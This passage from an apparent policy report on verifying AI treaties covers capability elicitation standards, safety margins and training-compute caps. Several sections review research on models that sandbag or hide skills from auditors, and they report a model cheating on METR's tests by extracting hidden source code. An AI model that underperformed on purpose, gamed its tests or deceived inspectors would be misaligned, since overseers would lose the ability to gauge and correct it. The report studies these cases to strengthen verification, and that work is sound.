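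Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give more recent examples but no single multiplier for them. They separate gains from more computation at the time of use, gains from the system around the model, and gains from restricted assets. A technique called recursive self-aggregation let Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, perform about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. People outside the developer can also find such methods. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for hacking. Once a scaffold exists, others can copy it at almost no cost.

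A special problem for a treaty is restricted assets, such as the secret software vulnerabilities, unpublished data on pathogens or expertise in weapons design that a government may hold. A model that works with them may do things it cannot do in any outside test. Goemans and colleagues say the size of this gain is very hard to estimate because the assets are secret. International inspectors would have the same difficulty, and no amount of extra testing would solve it unless the state shared its secrets with them.

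Goemans and colleagues argue that limits on models need to be complemented, not replaced, by controls on the systems, companies and computing services around them. Because a model's absolute ceiling is increasingly hard to find, they also suggest that testers ask what an actor with given resources could draw out of the model in a given time. This suggestion, like Barnett and Thiergart's similar point about misuse, helps less when the suspected party is a state.

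Researchers can measure the effect of later methods on an old model only by retesting it with them. Few have a reason to, because developers replace their best models within months and the interesting work moves to the new ones. But a state that wanted to break a treaty secretly would have a reason to apply later methods to an old model.

### Models that researchers trained to hide a skill

A model can also score below its ability because of how it was trained, or because a low score would serve one of its aims. Researchers study this by building models with a skill they know is there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. They could measure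 the full skill by supplying the password, a positive control that most hazard tests lack, and so could tell how much of it each method had recovered.

The researchers tried four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. The most effective way to recover the hidden performance was to train the locked model on correct worked answers, usually from a stronger model. For tasks with long answers, one worked answer was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches little and is easy to memorise. Training on one subject also tended to unlock the others, even when each had its own password.

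Retraining fell short in two situations. On explaining faults in code, the model never recovered its full performance, however many worked answers the researchers used. When the answers came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked model did better than its teacher but often stayed far below its own hidden level. This supports Barnett and Thiergart's doubt about retraining for skills that go beyond what humans know.

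If testers cannot produce good answers but can recognise them, they can reward the model whenever it gets something right. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this usually worked for code, but only when the weak behaviour produced some correct answers to reward. On mathematics, the locked model imitated a very weak model, so it seldom found a correct solution and recovered much less of its hidden ability.

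In an experiment with very small models, those that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that had learned it afterwards, though all of them eventually unlocked.

*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, used a technique called circuit-breaking to make a tougher lock, which altered the model's internal representations as well as its answers. On multiple-choice questions, well-chosen prompts still recovered the skill from both the ordinary and the tougher lock, while steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, recovered it from neither. When the task was writing code, only further training recovered the skill from the tougher lock. A tester who had tried prompts only on multiple-choice questions would therefore have overestimated how well they work. The paper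 recommends further training wherever testers can do it, and it found that combining techniques helped.

Newer work looks for methods that do not need retraining. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) claims to match fine-tuning using about 40 pairs of recordings of the model's internal signals, with one honest and one underperforming recording in each pair. For its password-locked models, though, the honest recordings come from runs with the password, which an inspector would not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) recognises this problem. Its experimenters write the first words of the model's answer and use the result as a stand-in for honest behaviour. This recovers only part of the skill, so the reference is imperfect.

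An older way to detect deliberate underperformance is to add random noise to the model. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that this raised the scores of models instructed to underperform. Noise should lower the scores of a model that is not underperforming on purpose, so an improvement is suspicious.

In all these experiments the researchers planted the hidden skill, usually with a simple rule about when to show it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a naturally hidden skill may depend on circumstances in much more complicated ways and may be harder to bring out. They also did not study developers who set out to deceive auditors and who might build a model to resist further training, so the good results from retraining do not yet cover the case that would matter most for a treaty.

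### Whether auditors can tell who is underperforming

Recovering a skill from a model known to hide one is easier than finding out which models hide skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an AISI study with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this with two teams. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on purpose and three that were honest. Two of the honest models had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. The other team had to identify which models were underperforming on purpose.

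In the first round the auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect internal signals for signs of deception, but they could not retrain the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, the one that underperformed only on hacking tasks. They wrongly flagged all three honest models and recommended deploying the one that underperformed across the board. In the second round they had 80 more hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked answers. They classified two of the five correctly, the model that underperformed across the board and one honest model, but lost confidence in their correct verdict on the model that underperformed only on hacking tasks.

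Retraining worked much better than that score suggests. Training on one worked answer raised both underperforming models to at least their full hidden level. The auditors did not have time to try this on the hacking tasks, and the researchers established it only afterwards. On those tasks, the single example raised the score by 35 percentage points and the password raised it by only 13, so the training had apparently taught the model something as well as uncovering what it knew. Honest models improved too, one by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model was hiding anything.

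The worked answer had to come from the task under test. Training on a different task helped with the model that underperformed on everything, but could fail with the one that underperformed only on some tasks. Training the models not to refuse requests recovered none of the missing performance. To draw out a hidden weapons skill this way, inspectors might therefore need a correct worked example of what the treaty forbids.

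One of the wrongly flagged models was a copy of a small, harmless model that the auditors already had as a reference. The other team had padded it with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger. The auditors expected a model of that size to do better and took its poor results for concealment. A state with an inefficient model could face the same suspicion. Taylor and colleagues point out that the rules of the game pushed the auditors towards extreme verdicts, since they could win only by giving high probabilities for the models that were hiding ability and low ones for the rest.

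The October 2026 paper *What Lies Beyond Perception* gives a reason to expect such mistakes. It proves that behavioural tests alone cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities unless the model cooperates. Even a sharper observer does not help if the model exactly imitates a weaker model. In the paper's idealised setting, a detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment flags every honest model that is weaker than the evaluator and clears the capable model that pretends to be the evaluator's equal.

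The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a real model could work one out, and an imperfect one may leave traces. The proof is consistent with the success of retraining, because the theory counts a retrained model as a different model. In practice, this suggests that inspectors who may only ask questions are in a much worse position than inspectors who may change the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The section on fixed test rules covers what inspectors should do about a state that hands over the wrong model.

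### A model that cheats on the test

Some models get round a test instead of failing it. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on long tasks, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software work, this time at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR could score these attempts in three ways:

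| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes most of the information about the longest tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

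It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A treaty inspector could find it harder to rely on figures from the party being inspected. The problem also extends beyond one model. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In that field the cheating is itself some evidence of capability, because a model that breaks into its own test environment has shown part of the skill that a ban on automated hacking would cover.

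### Where the evidence gives a range

For software and hacking, these measurements give a range for the shortfall. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by 7 to 60 percentage points, and with twenty times as many tokens, leading models could complete hacking tasks about seven times as long. Both figures are minimums, because a better method may exist. They also aren't averages, because people rarely report that a new scaffold changed nothing. OpenAI, for example, wrote about the two settings because the effect surprised it.

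These results are also in different units. A gain of 36 points on a puzzle game, a sevenfold increase in task length and a twentyfold gain in training compute cannot be converted into one another, and none of them measures how close a model is to a particular weapon. Turning such figures into a distance below the banned threshold requires further assumptions, which the section on safety margins covers.

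This section has no comparable range for biological and chemical weapons. The flat HealthBench scores come from health questions, which are a poor stand-in for laboratory work. If AISI is right that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own results, it may help less with laboratory experiments that take days to produce a result. The gain from secret data on pathogens could be larger, but its size is unknown.

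There is also no figure for how far tests fall short on models that hide what they can do. Retraining restored a known skill in most of the experiments, but Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often auditors would detect concealment. Nobody has measured e, the elicitation error in the formula for sensitivity, for a model that a state has built to deceive inspectors.

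## Fixing the test effort and the decision rule in advance

Inspectors can know exactly what they tried on a model, though not what a better method would have revealed. An elicitation standard therefore bases the legal rule on what they tried. The treaty parties agree on the test and its consequences beforehand, and then accept the outcome.

A standard needs to specify how a model is tested as well as the pass mark, which is the score at which the model counts as having the capability, such as three successes in ten simulated break-ins. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, fell on either side of 80% depending on the harness. If a treaty set the pass mark at 80% without specifying a harness, two teams could both follow the rules and reach opposite verdicts on the model.

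### What the parties have to settle

If the standard leaves any of these nine points open, one side gains room to steer the result.

- Who tests: neither side will accept a team that the other controls, and the developer's engineers know the model best. Inspectors from several parties could run the test while the state's own engineers answer their questions.
- Access: the parties decide whether testers see only the model's answers or also its internal signals, whether they get a version without refusal training, and whether they may retrain it. Without retraining, a clean result means little if the model may be hiding something.
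- Tools: the standard names the harnesses and software that testers must try. It also sets the cap on outside help.
- Expert hours and compute: both need figures, including a token budget for each attempt and a FLOP limit on retraining.
- Attempts: the number follows from the success rate that the treaty bans and the risk of wrongly clearing a model that the parties accept.
- Scoring: an average over attempts and the best of several attempts measure different things. Testers also need a rule for attempts in which the model cheated, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that choice.
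- Stopping rule: this tells testers when they may stop improving their method and run the final test.
- Legal consequence: each possible result needs one.
- Expiry: the parties name the date or event after which the result no longer counts.

If the model cheats, one workable rule is to void the attempt, fix the flaw in the test environment and try again, up to a fixed number of times. If the model is still cheating after that, the test has no result. Where the banned skill is hacking, breaking out of the test environment could count as a successful attempt.

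An unfinished test needs its own legal consequence, whether the state refused access or time ran out. If it counted as a pass, a state could pass by stalling. So a standard needs three outcomes: the model reached the banned threshold, the testers completed the protocol and the model did not reach the threshold, or the testers did not complete the protocol. Only the second should earn a certificate.

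### What both sides gain by agreeing first

A standard for test effort lets a government report what its testers did, and not only that they found nothing. To use invented figures, it could report that twelve testers with the right to retrain the model spent 40 working days on it and ran 29 attempts with 50 million tokens each, and that none succeeded. Another government can compare that with what its own experts could do, and ask how often the same protocol detects the capability in a reference model known to have it.

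Advance agreement also stops both sides from repeating the test until they get the result they want. Suppose again that the banned success rate is 10% and the model must fail 29 attempts in a row to pass. A model exactly at the banned rate passes about 5% of the time. If the state may run the whole test ten times in private and submit its best run, the chance of at least one pass rises to 38%. An accuser could also abuse repetition. A model with a 1% success rate, well below the threshold, passes a single test 75% of the time, but if the accuser may order ten tests and needs only one failure, the model passes all ten just 5% of the time.

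The certificate is a legal status, and a model that holds it may still have the capability. The parties agree to treat the model as compliant, knowing that some certified models will not be.

### Company reports without a standard

AI companies' 2025 reports on their own models show how much freedom testers have when nobody has fixed the rules. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The difference between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

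Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Meta concluded from a set of hacking tests that its model was not dangerous. When outside researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one group of them rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion was probably correct, but its tests did not establish it.

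The decision rules were no firmer. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI called the fourth close to saturation, meaning that it could hardly distinguish between strong models any more. The company still judged the model to be below its threshold for high risk and did not explain what result would have changed that judgment. The companies broke no rule, because they had not promised any particular test effort. A state bound only by a ban on a capability would have the same freedom, and it could report low scores without lying.

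### What existing protocols fix

METR (2024) gives the most detailed procedure for deciding when testers have tried hard enough. Testers divide the tasks into a practice set and a final set, work on the practice set, and sort the model's failures into three kinds. *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task, as when a model refuses or a harness cuts off the instructions. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on one task and hurts on another, for example when a model checks every step and runs out of tokens.

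Testers must fix spurious failures, even in the final test, or count those runs as successes. They try to fix real failures on the practice set but leave them unfixed in the final test, and they may treat tradeoffs either way. They may stop practising once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or once they have dealt with the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing. An outside reviewer can then read the transcripts of the final runs and check that each remaining failure is a kind the rules allow. The testers also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team later tries to find one.

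In a treaty, the dispute would shift to how failures are classified, because an accuser would call most of them spurious and a declaring state would call them real. METR acknowledges that testers who wrongly treat failures as spurious may overestimate a model's capabilities. It also describes the procedure as an informed guess that it had not yet used for a full evaluation, and it labelled the collection containing the procedure a "beta", version 0.1.

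UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist for the institute's own researchers. They choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the data they use to tune their methods, and report what failed and what worked. They should also try every prompting technique that might improve performance. The checklist treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, which suits a research team better than a treaty, because outsiders must be able to identify a breach of a treaty.

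The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) has more legal weight. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission says companies can rely on its safety chapter to comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act. An appendix requires them to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, and to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Evaluators get the access they need, which may include internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum testing time for most risks. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which was too short to fix the failures that looked fixable, and it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

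Outside evaluators must also take part, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that found nobody qualified must account for the extra uncertainty, but it doesn't have to wait. Companies also write their own criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

A duty to use the "state of the art" grows as methods improve, unlike a list of named methods, but it invites argument about what the state of the art was on the day of the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practice of eight companies with this appendix. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records flexible token limits in the hacking tests and, in some weapons-related tests, scoring that counts a task as solved if one of five attempts succeeds. A company can name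 such methods without making clear whether it used enough of them.

NIST, the US national standards agency, took comments on its draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until the end of March 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not China. Its guide recommends using two to five test items for first experiments and 70–80% of the items for tuning, with 20–30% held back for the final run. It also recommends that testers keep full logs, search them for cheating and record every setting they tried. If a treaty bans a 10% success rate across a family of tasks, testers need at least 29 held-back tasks, so a set of 100 is barely large enough, since at most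 30 of them would be held back.

The guide does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of *agents* (models that use tools over many steps), expert-level assessments, and studies of how much a model helps a person. A ban on automated hacking or weapons assistance would need these tests most. For agents, the guide refers evaluators to other documents, including METR's 2024 protocol.

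Registering a test plan in advance is a practice from medicine, where most jurisdictions require it for drug trials. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts it to AI. Evaluators file a plan and must document and justify any later departure from it. *PREP-Eval* also suggests that the protocol could serve as the requirements in an evaluation contract. A treaty would need to be stricter and require both sides to consent to any change after filing, because a justification that satisfies a journal's readers won't satisfy a rival government.

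Between them, these documents cover most of the nine points, though rarely with a number.

| Point | Closest existing rule | What a treaty would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | European Commission: qualified outside evaluators, independent of the company | The share of testers from each party |
| Access | European Commission: internal signals and the least restricted version, as appropriate | A right to retrain that the state cannot refuse |
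| Tools | METR: the best available scaffolding and tools | Named versions and a cap on outside help |
| Hours and compute | European Commission: at least 20 business days for most risks | Team size and computing budget |
| Attempts | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: several per item | A number that follows from the banned success rate |
| Scoring | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: full logs and a search for cheating | How an attempt with cheating counts |
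| Stopping rule | METR: deal with the five main causes of failure | Who decides which failures are spurious |
| Legal consequence | European Commission: the company applies its own criteria | A consequence that binds both sides |
| Expiry | European Commission: a model used as a safe reference can lose that status | A date and a list of events that end the certificate |

### Trying at least as hard as the adversary

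Barnett and Thiergart remark that testers need only outdo the people they fear, which gives the parties a way to decide how much effort is enough. Under this *matching condition*, a test that finds no dangerous capability limits the risk only if the testers were at least as good as the adversary at drawing it out. A hundred full-time testers probably meet the condition for lone terrorists, because the testers are more numerous and better trained. Newly published techniques reach both groups, so the testers can keep their lead by repeating the test. They don't meet the condition for everyone who would experiment with the model if its weights were public. A certificate should therefore lapse if the state publishes the weights or somebody steals them.

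To apply the condition, the parties have to describe the adversary in numbers. The European Commission does this for a different purpose, protecting model weights from theft. Its reference attacker is roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to a million euros. If several months means four, that is about 850 person-days, and a team would need about 42 people to match it in 20 business days.

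If the adversary is the declaring state, inspectors have no realistic chance of matching its effort. Five hundred engineers working for two years would put in about 220,000 person-days. Technique matters too, because a team that knows the best technique can do in a day what others do in a month, so inspectors should try to obtain the state's techniques. A standard could require the state to hand over its best harness and its own test records, and to make available the engineers who ran the tests, with a penalty for holding anything back. This would narrow the gap if the state cooperates, but a state that has decided to cheat will withhold its best harness. For such a state, the certificate shows only what the inspectors could do, and the treaty needs some other way, such as a safety margin, to allow for what the state could do beyond that.

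The matching condition also applies to the model. Taylor and colleagues found that retraining may not remove concealment unless it covers the tasks where the model holds back. METR's split between practice and final tasks is a sound protection against methods that suit only the practice tasks, but it can leave the tasks where the model holds back out of the training. If testers randomly split ten tasks into two groups of five and the model holds back on only one, there is a 50% chance that this task falls in the final set and the training never covers it. The standard should therefore require several tasks for each banned skill, with some in each set.

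### A published test and a secret one

If the tasks are public, the state can train its model to fail them. Developers of ordinary benchmarks worry that a model has seen the answers and will score too high, but a state under a treaty wants a low score. METR cites this risk as one reason to include elicitation in the test, since a model adjusted to fail particular tasks may still have most of the underlying ability.

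Keeping the tasks secret prevents that, but the state then has to accept the result of a test it has never seen. The tasks may be faulty, or a rival may have written them so that almost any model succeeds. Secret tasks also don't stay secret once they run on computers the state controls. Under the Code, companies may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's test inputs without permission, but that promise is hard to enforce against a government on its own territory.

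NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will first cover models that handle both images and text. Developers join the programme voluntarily and want a good score, so a secret test suits both sides better than it would in a treaty.

The parties to a treaty could publish everything about a test except the selection of tasks. They would jointly write a large pool of tasks, agree on the scoring, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the pool, a short code that would change if anyone altered a task. On the day of the test, they would draw the tasks at random. Afterwards the tested state could read the tasks used, check them against the fingerprint and object to any that were faulty. If the pool has 1,000 tasks, the test uses 30, and the state has secretly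 obtained 900 and trained its model to fail them, there is about a 96% chance that the test includes at least one task the model was not prepared for.

The arithmetic assumes that the state's training makes the model fail only at particular tasks. A model that has learned to fail at every task of a certain kind, or to work properly only after a password, will fail the whole pool, so testers who select tasks at random still need the right to retrain the model. Each test also uses up 30 tasks, and writing realistic tasks about biological weapons would itself create dangerous documents. The parties might have to let a small joint group hold those tasks, and then not every government could check them.

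### When a certificate runs out

*The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have sometimes drawn abilities out of a model long after its release, and the developer may have trained the model further in the meantime. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time.

Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code, companies run lighter tests at *trigger points*, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. The Future of Life Institute's online copy includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting, who recommend reviewing the Code regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Two years may be reasonable for rewriting a standard, which governments have to negotiate, but it is too long for a certificate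 to remain valid, given how much a corrected harness added to GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

A certificate could expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the model is retrained more than the treaty allows or a discovery makes the old test obsolete. The parties need an objective signal that such a discovery has happened, because an accuser could call any new paper a breakthrough. They could keep a few older models in storage and retest them each year with the newest methods. If a stored model's score rose by more than an agreed amount, every certificate based on the old methods would lapse. The retests would also provide the missing measurements of how much later methods add to an unchanged model's score.

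The parties also have to decide what happens to a state whose certified model exceeds the threshold on retest. A fair rule would excuse the period before the retest, provided the state had disclosed what it knew, and give it a fixed period to lock away or destroy the weights. Treating the state as having been in breach all along would leave certificates with little value, while letting it keep the model would make the retest pointless.

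### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A state can pass any test by submitting a weaker model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat this as one of three difficulties in testing a rival's AI: inspectors must be sure they have the right model, the process must be secure for both sides, and the test must be effective. They assume that a well-resourced government is trying to evade the rules.

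Their main technical proposal is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The state loads its weights and the inspectors load their tasks, and neither can read what the other put in. To prove that the model is genuine, the state shows that the protected environment runs the same code and weights during the test as during training or everyday use. The chips would compute a fingerprint of the weights in both cases, and the inspectors would compare the two. Nvidia's AI chips already offer a version of this. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal forms to be available soon, but warned that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state.

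Fingerprints would also help determine when a test result expires. Any further training changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. Inspectors who periodically checked the running model would see that it had changed since they tested it, and would then have to decide whether the change was small enough to ignore. If inspectors have the right to retrain the model, they may produce a more dangerous one than they received. Retraining should take place inside the protected environment, and the standard should require inspectors to erase the result.

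Until the hardware is good enough, inspectors' access can partly replace it. The state could copy the weights in the inspectors' presence from a running server they had chosen, as is done with samples at a chemical site. If the fingerprints didn't match or the state refused to make the copy, the test would have no result and the state would not get a certificate.

None of this finds a second model in a data centre that the state has not declared, because even a perfect elicitation standard covers only the models that the inspectors know exist. To detect hidden models, Scher and Thiergart rely on counting the chips in known data centres, watching them with cameras, and accounting for enough of the chips' working hours to show that too few remain for a secret training run. They also expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective.

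## Setting the limit below the banned capability

Tests done to an elicitation standard show what inspectors managed to draw out of a model, and a state with more time and better techniques may get more out of it. A treaty can allow for that with a safety margin, which is the distance between the banned threshold and a lower action line where restrictions begin. At that line, the parties could take measures short of a ban, such as requiring more frequent tests, putting inspectors on site or stopping further training.

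### How wide the margin has to be

A model that tested below the banned threshold may still be above it for three reasons. Better methods might have drawn out more, the model may have improved since the test, and the measurement itself may be wrong. The margin needs an allowance for each, so the rule is to restrict a model when

B ≥ T − (G + D + E)

As before, B is the best test result and T is the banned threshold. G is the allowance for the elicitation gap, D for growth before the next test, and E for measurement error. The right-hand side is the action line.

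Capability has no natural unit, but each allowance can be expressed as a multiple of training compute, like the compute-equivalent gains described earlier. The limit is then set by dividing by the allowances instead of subtracting them. Suppose that ordinary tests first find the banned capability in models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If better methods can add as much capability as five times the compute would, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP may already have it. If training compute can also grow fourfold between tests, a model inspected at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could reach 2 × 10²⁵ before the next inspection. The restrictions therefore have to begin at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one-twentieth of the level at which ordinary tests would find the capability. A further 1.5-fold allowance for measurement error would increase the margin from 20-fold to 30-fold.

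Measurement error can make the measured capability too high or too low, so repeated tests will average some of it out. The elicitation gap and growth can only make the true capability higher than the measured one, so the parties should include both in full in the safety margin.

The size of the margin depends heavily on the interval between tests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite estimates that the compute behind leading models grows four to five times a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year, so a fourfold increase takes six to seven months. Inspectors who came once a year would need a margin of 60 to 75 times, even if the gap stayed at five.

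A margin in units of capability works the same way. Suppose a treaty banned models that could do hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. In AISI's tests, the larger of two token budgets let leading models complete tasks about seven times as long. If inspectors tested with the smaller budget and expected task lengths to double before the next test, they would have to set the limit at 40 / (7 × 2), or just under 3 hours. With the larger budget, they could drop the factor of seven and raise the limit to 20 hours, less an allowance for methods that nobody has tried. A state that wants a high limit therefore has a reason to help inspectors test well.

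The model of detection rates by Bova and colleagues gives another way to size the margin, which must be wider when tests are weaker. At the detection rate of 0.5 used earlier, parties that want an 80% chance of a warning by the time a model reaches the banned threshold should set the limit 3.2 levels below that threshold. For a 95% chance they would need a margin of 6 levels, which leaves little room for permitted models on a ten-level scale.

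### Buffers in company policies and the EU Code

AI companies wrote margins of this kind into their own safety policies before any government asked for them. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, and also every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for a test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies intended their tests to give warning before a model reached the dangerous level, so that no model would cross it between tests. The factor of four or six allows for growth between tests. Multiplying it by an elicitation gap of five gives a 20-fold margin for the fourfold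 interval and a 30-fold margin for the sixfold one.

These policies have since changed. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three months to six, and in February 2026 it rewrote the policy around published risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Google DeepMind's 2025 version uses an *alert threshold*, a test result indicating that a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company may move this threshold if progress speeds up.

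The EU's Code of Practice makes safety margins a general duty. Under its Commitment 4, set out on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, a company specifies what level of risk it accepts and then decides whether to go ahead with a model. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires the company to include a safety margin in that judgment. The margin must allow for possible improvements after the assessment (growth), for tests that didn't draw out the model's full capabilities (the elicitation gap), and for safeguards that fail or that users get around. A treaty that permits dangerous models behind safeguards would need this last allowance, but one that bans a capability outright would not.

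The Code calls for a margin appropriate to the risk but gives no number. METR's (2025) sample safety framework, written to fit the Code, likewise lists "appropriate safety margins" without a figure. That may be enough where a regulator can question a company about its choice. But two rival governments would disagree about which margin is appropriate, so a treaty has to contain the number or a procedure for setting it.

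### Caps on training compute

A capability test needs a model that is at least partly trained, and by then the dangerous model may exist. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write that they would prefer to limit training by the resulting model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They limit compute instead, because a state can declare it in advance and inspectors can check it. They also point out that once a state has trained a model that can do great harm, a treaty has to control every use of it, which requires far more intrusive inspection.

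Proposals for a cap on training compute run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. (The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP for a different purpose, as the point at which it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.) The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is among the most detailed. Its aim is to prevent *superintelligence*, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They propose these limits:

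| Training compute | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A report with the code, data and expected FLOP, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban, with possible exceptions |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | A ban, with possible exceptions |

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and a limit that is too high could do far more damage than one that is too low. They also want "a buffer against algorithmic progress", since models trained at the limit will become more capable every year. The separate cap on further training deals with part of the elicitation gap. By their count, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and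 the developers of many had published the weights. Although a treaty could not recall published weights, it could stop anyone from improving those models much.

The hardware limits are set to fit the training limits. A state may keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, where reporting begins, and about two years to perform 10²⁴, where the ban begins. A small unmonitored group could therefore reach the reporting threshold, but reaching the ban would be impractical.

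The draft's limit leaves little margin below models that already existed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a run at the legal limit would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year and gpt-oss-120B after about 18 months. The limit would freeze AI near its 2025 level only if algorithms stopped improving, so the draft also bans research into better training methods. Above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list.

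Inspectors would also test models that stay within the limits. Another version of the draft treaty appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing for such a treaty. Its *Article XIII* allows the treaty's agency to evaluate permitted models and use the results to decide whether the limits need revising. Agency officials would run the tests in their own facilities or in monitored data centres, and other states would not get access to a model unless its owner agreed.

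The asymmetry between positive and negative results also applies to these reviews. If a model trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP shows a worrying capability, the limit of 10²⁴ is too high. If no permitted model shows one, the limit may be low enough, or the tests may be poor. A sensible rule would let a positive result lower the limit at once but require more than clean tests to raise it, such as several years of retests in which new methods revealed little additional capability.

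The two versions of the draft also differ in what happens when officials are slow to respond. Under *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It website, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time. In the version by Scher and colleagues, no run may start until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing, so an overworked agency would delay runs rather than let them through.

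### How a fixed line loses its margin

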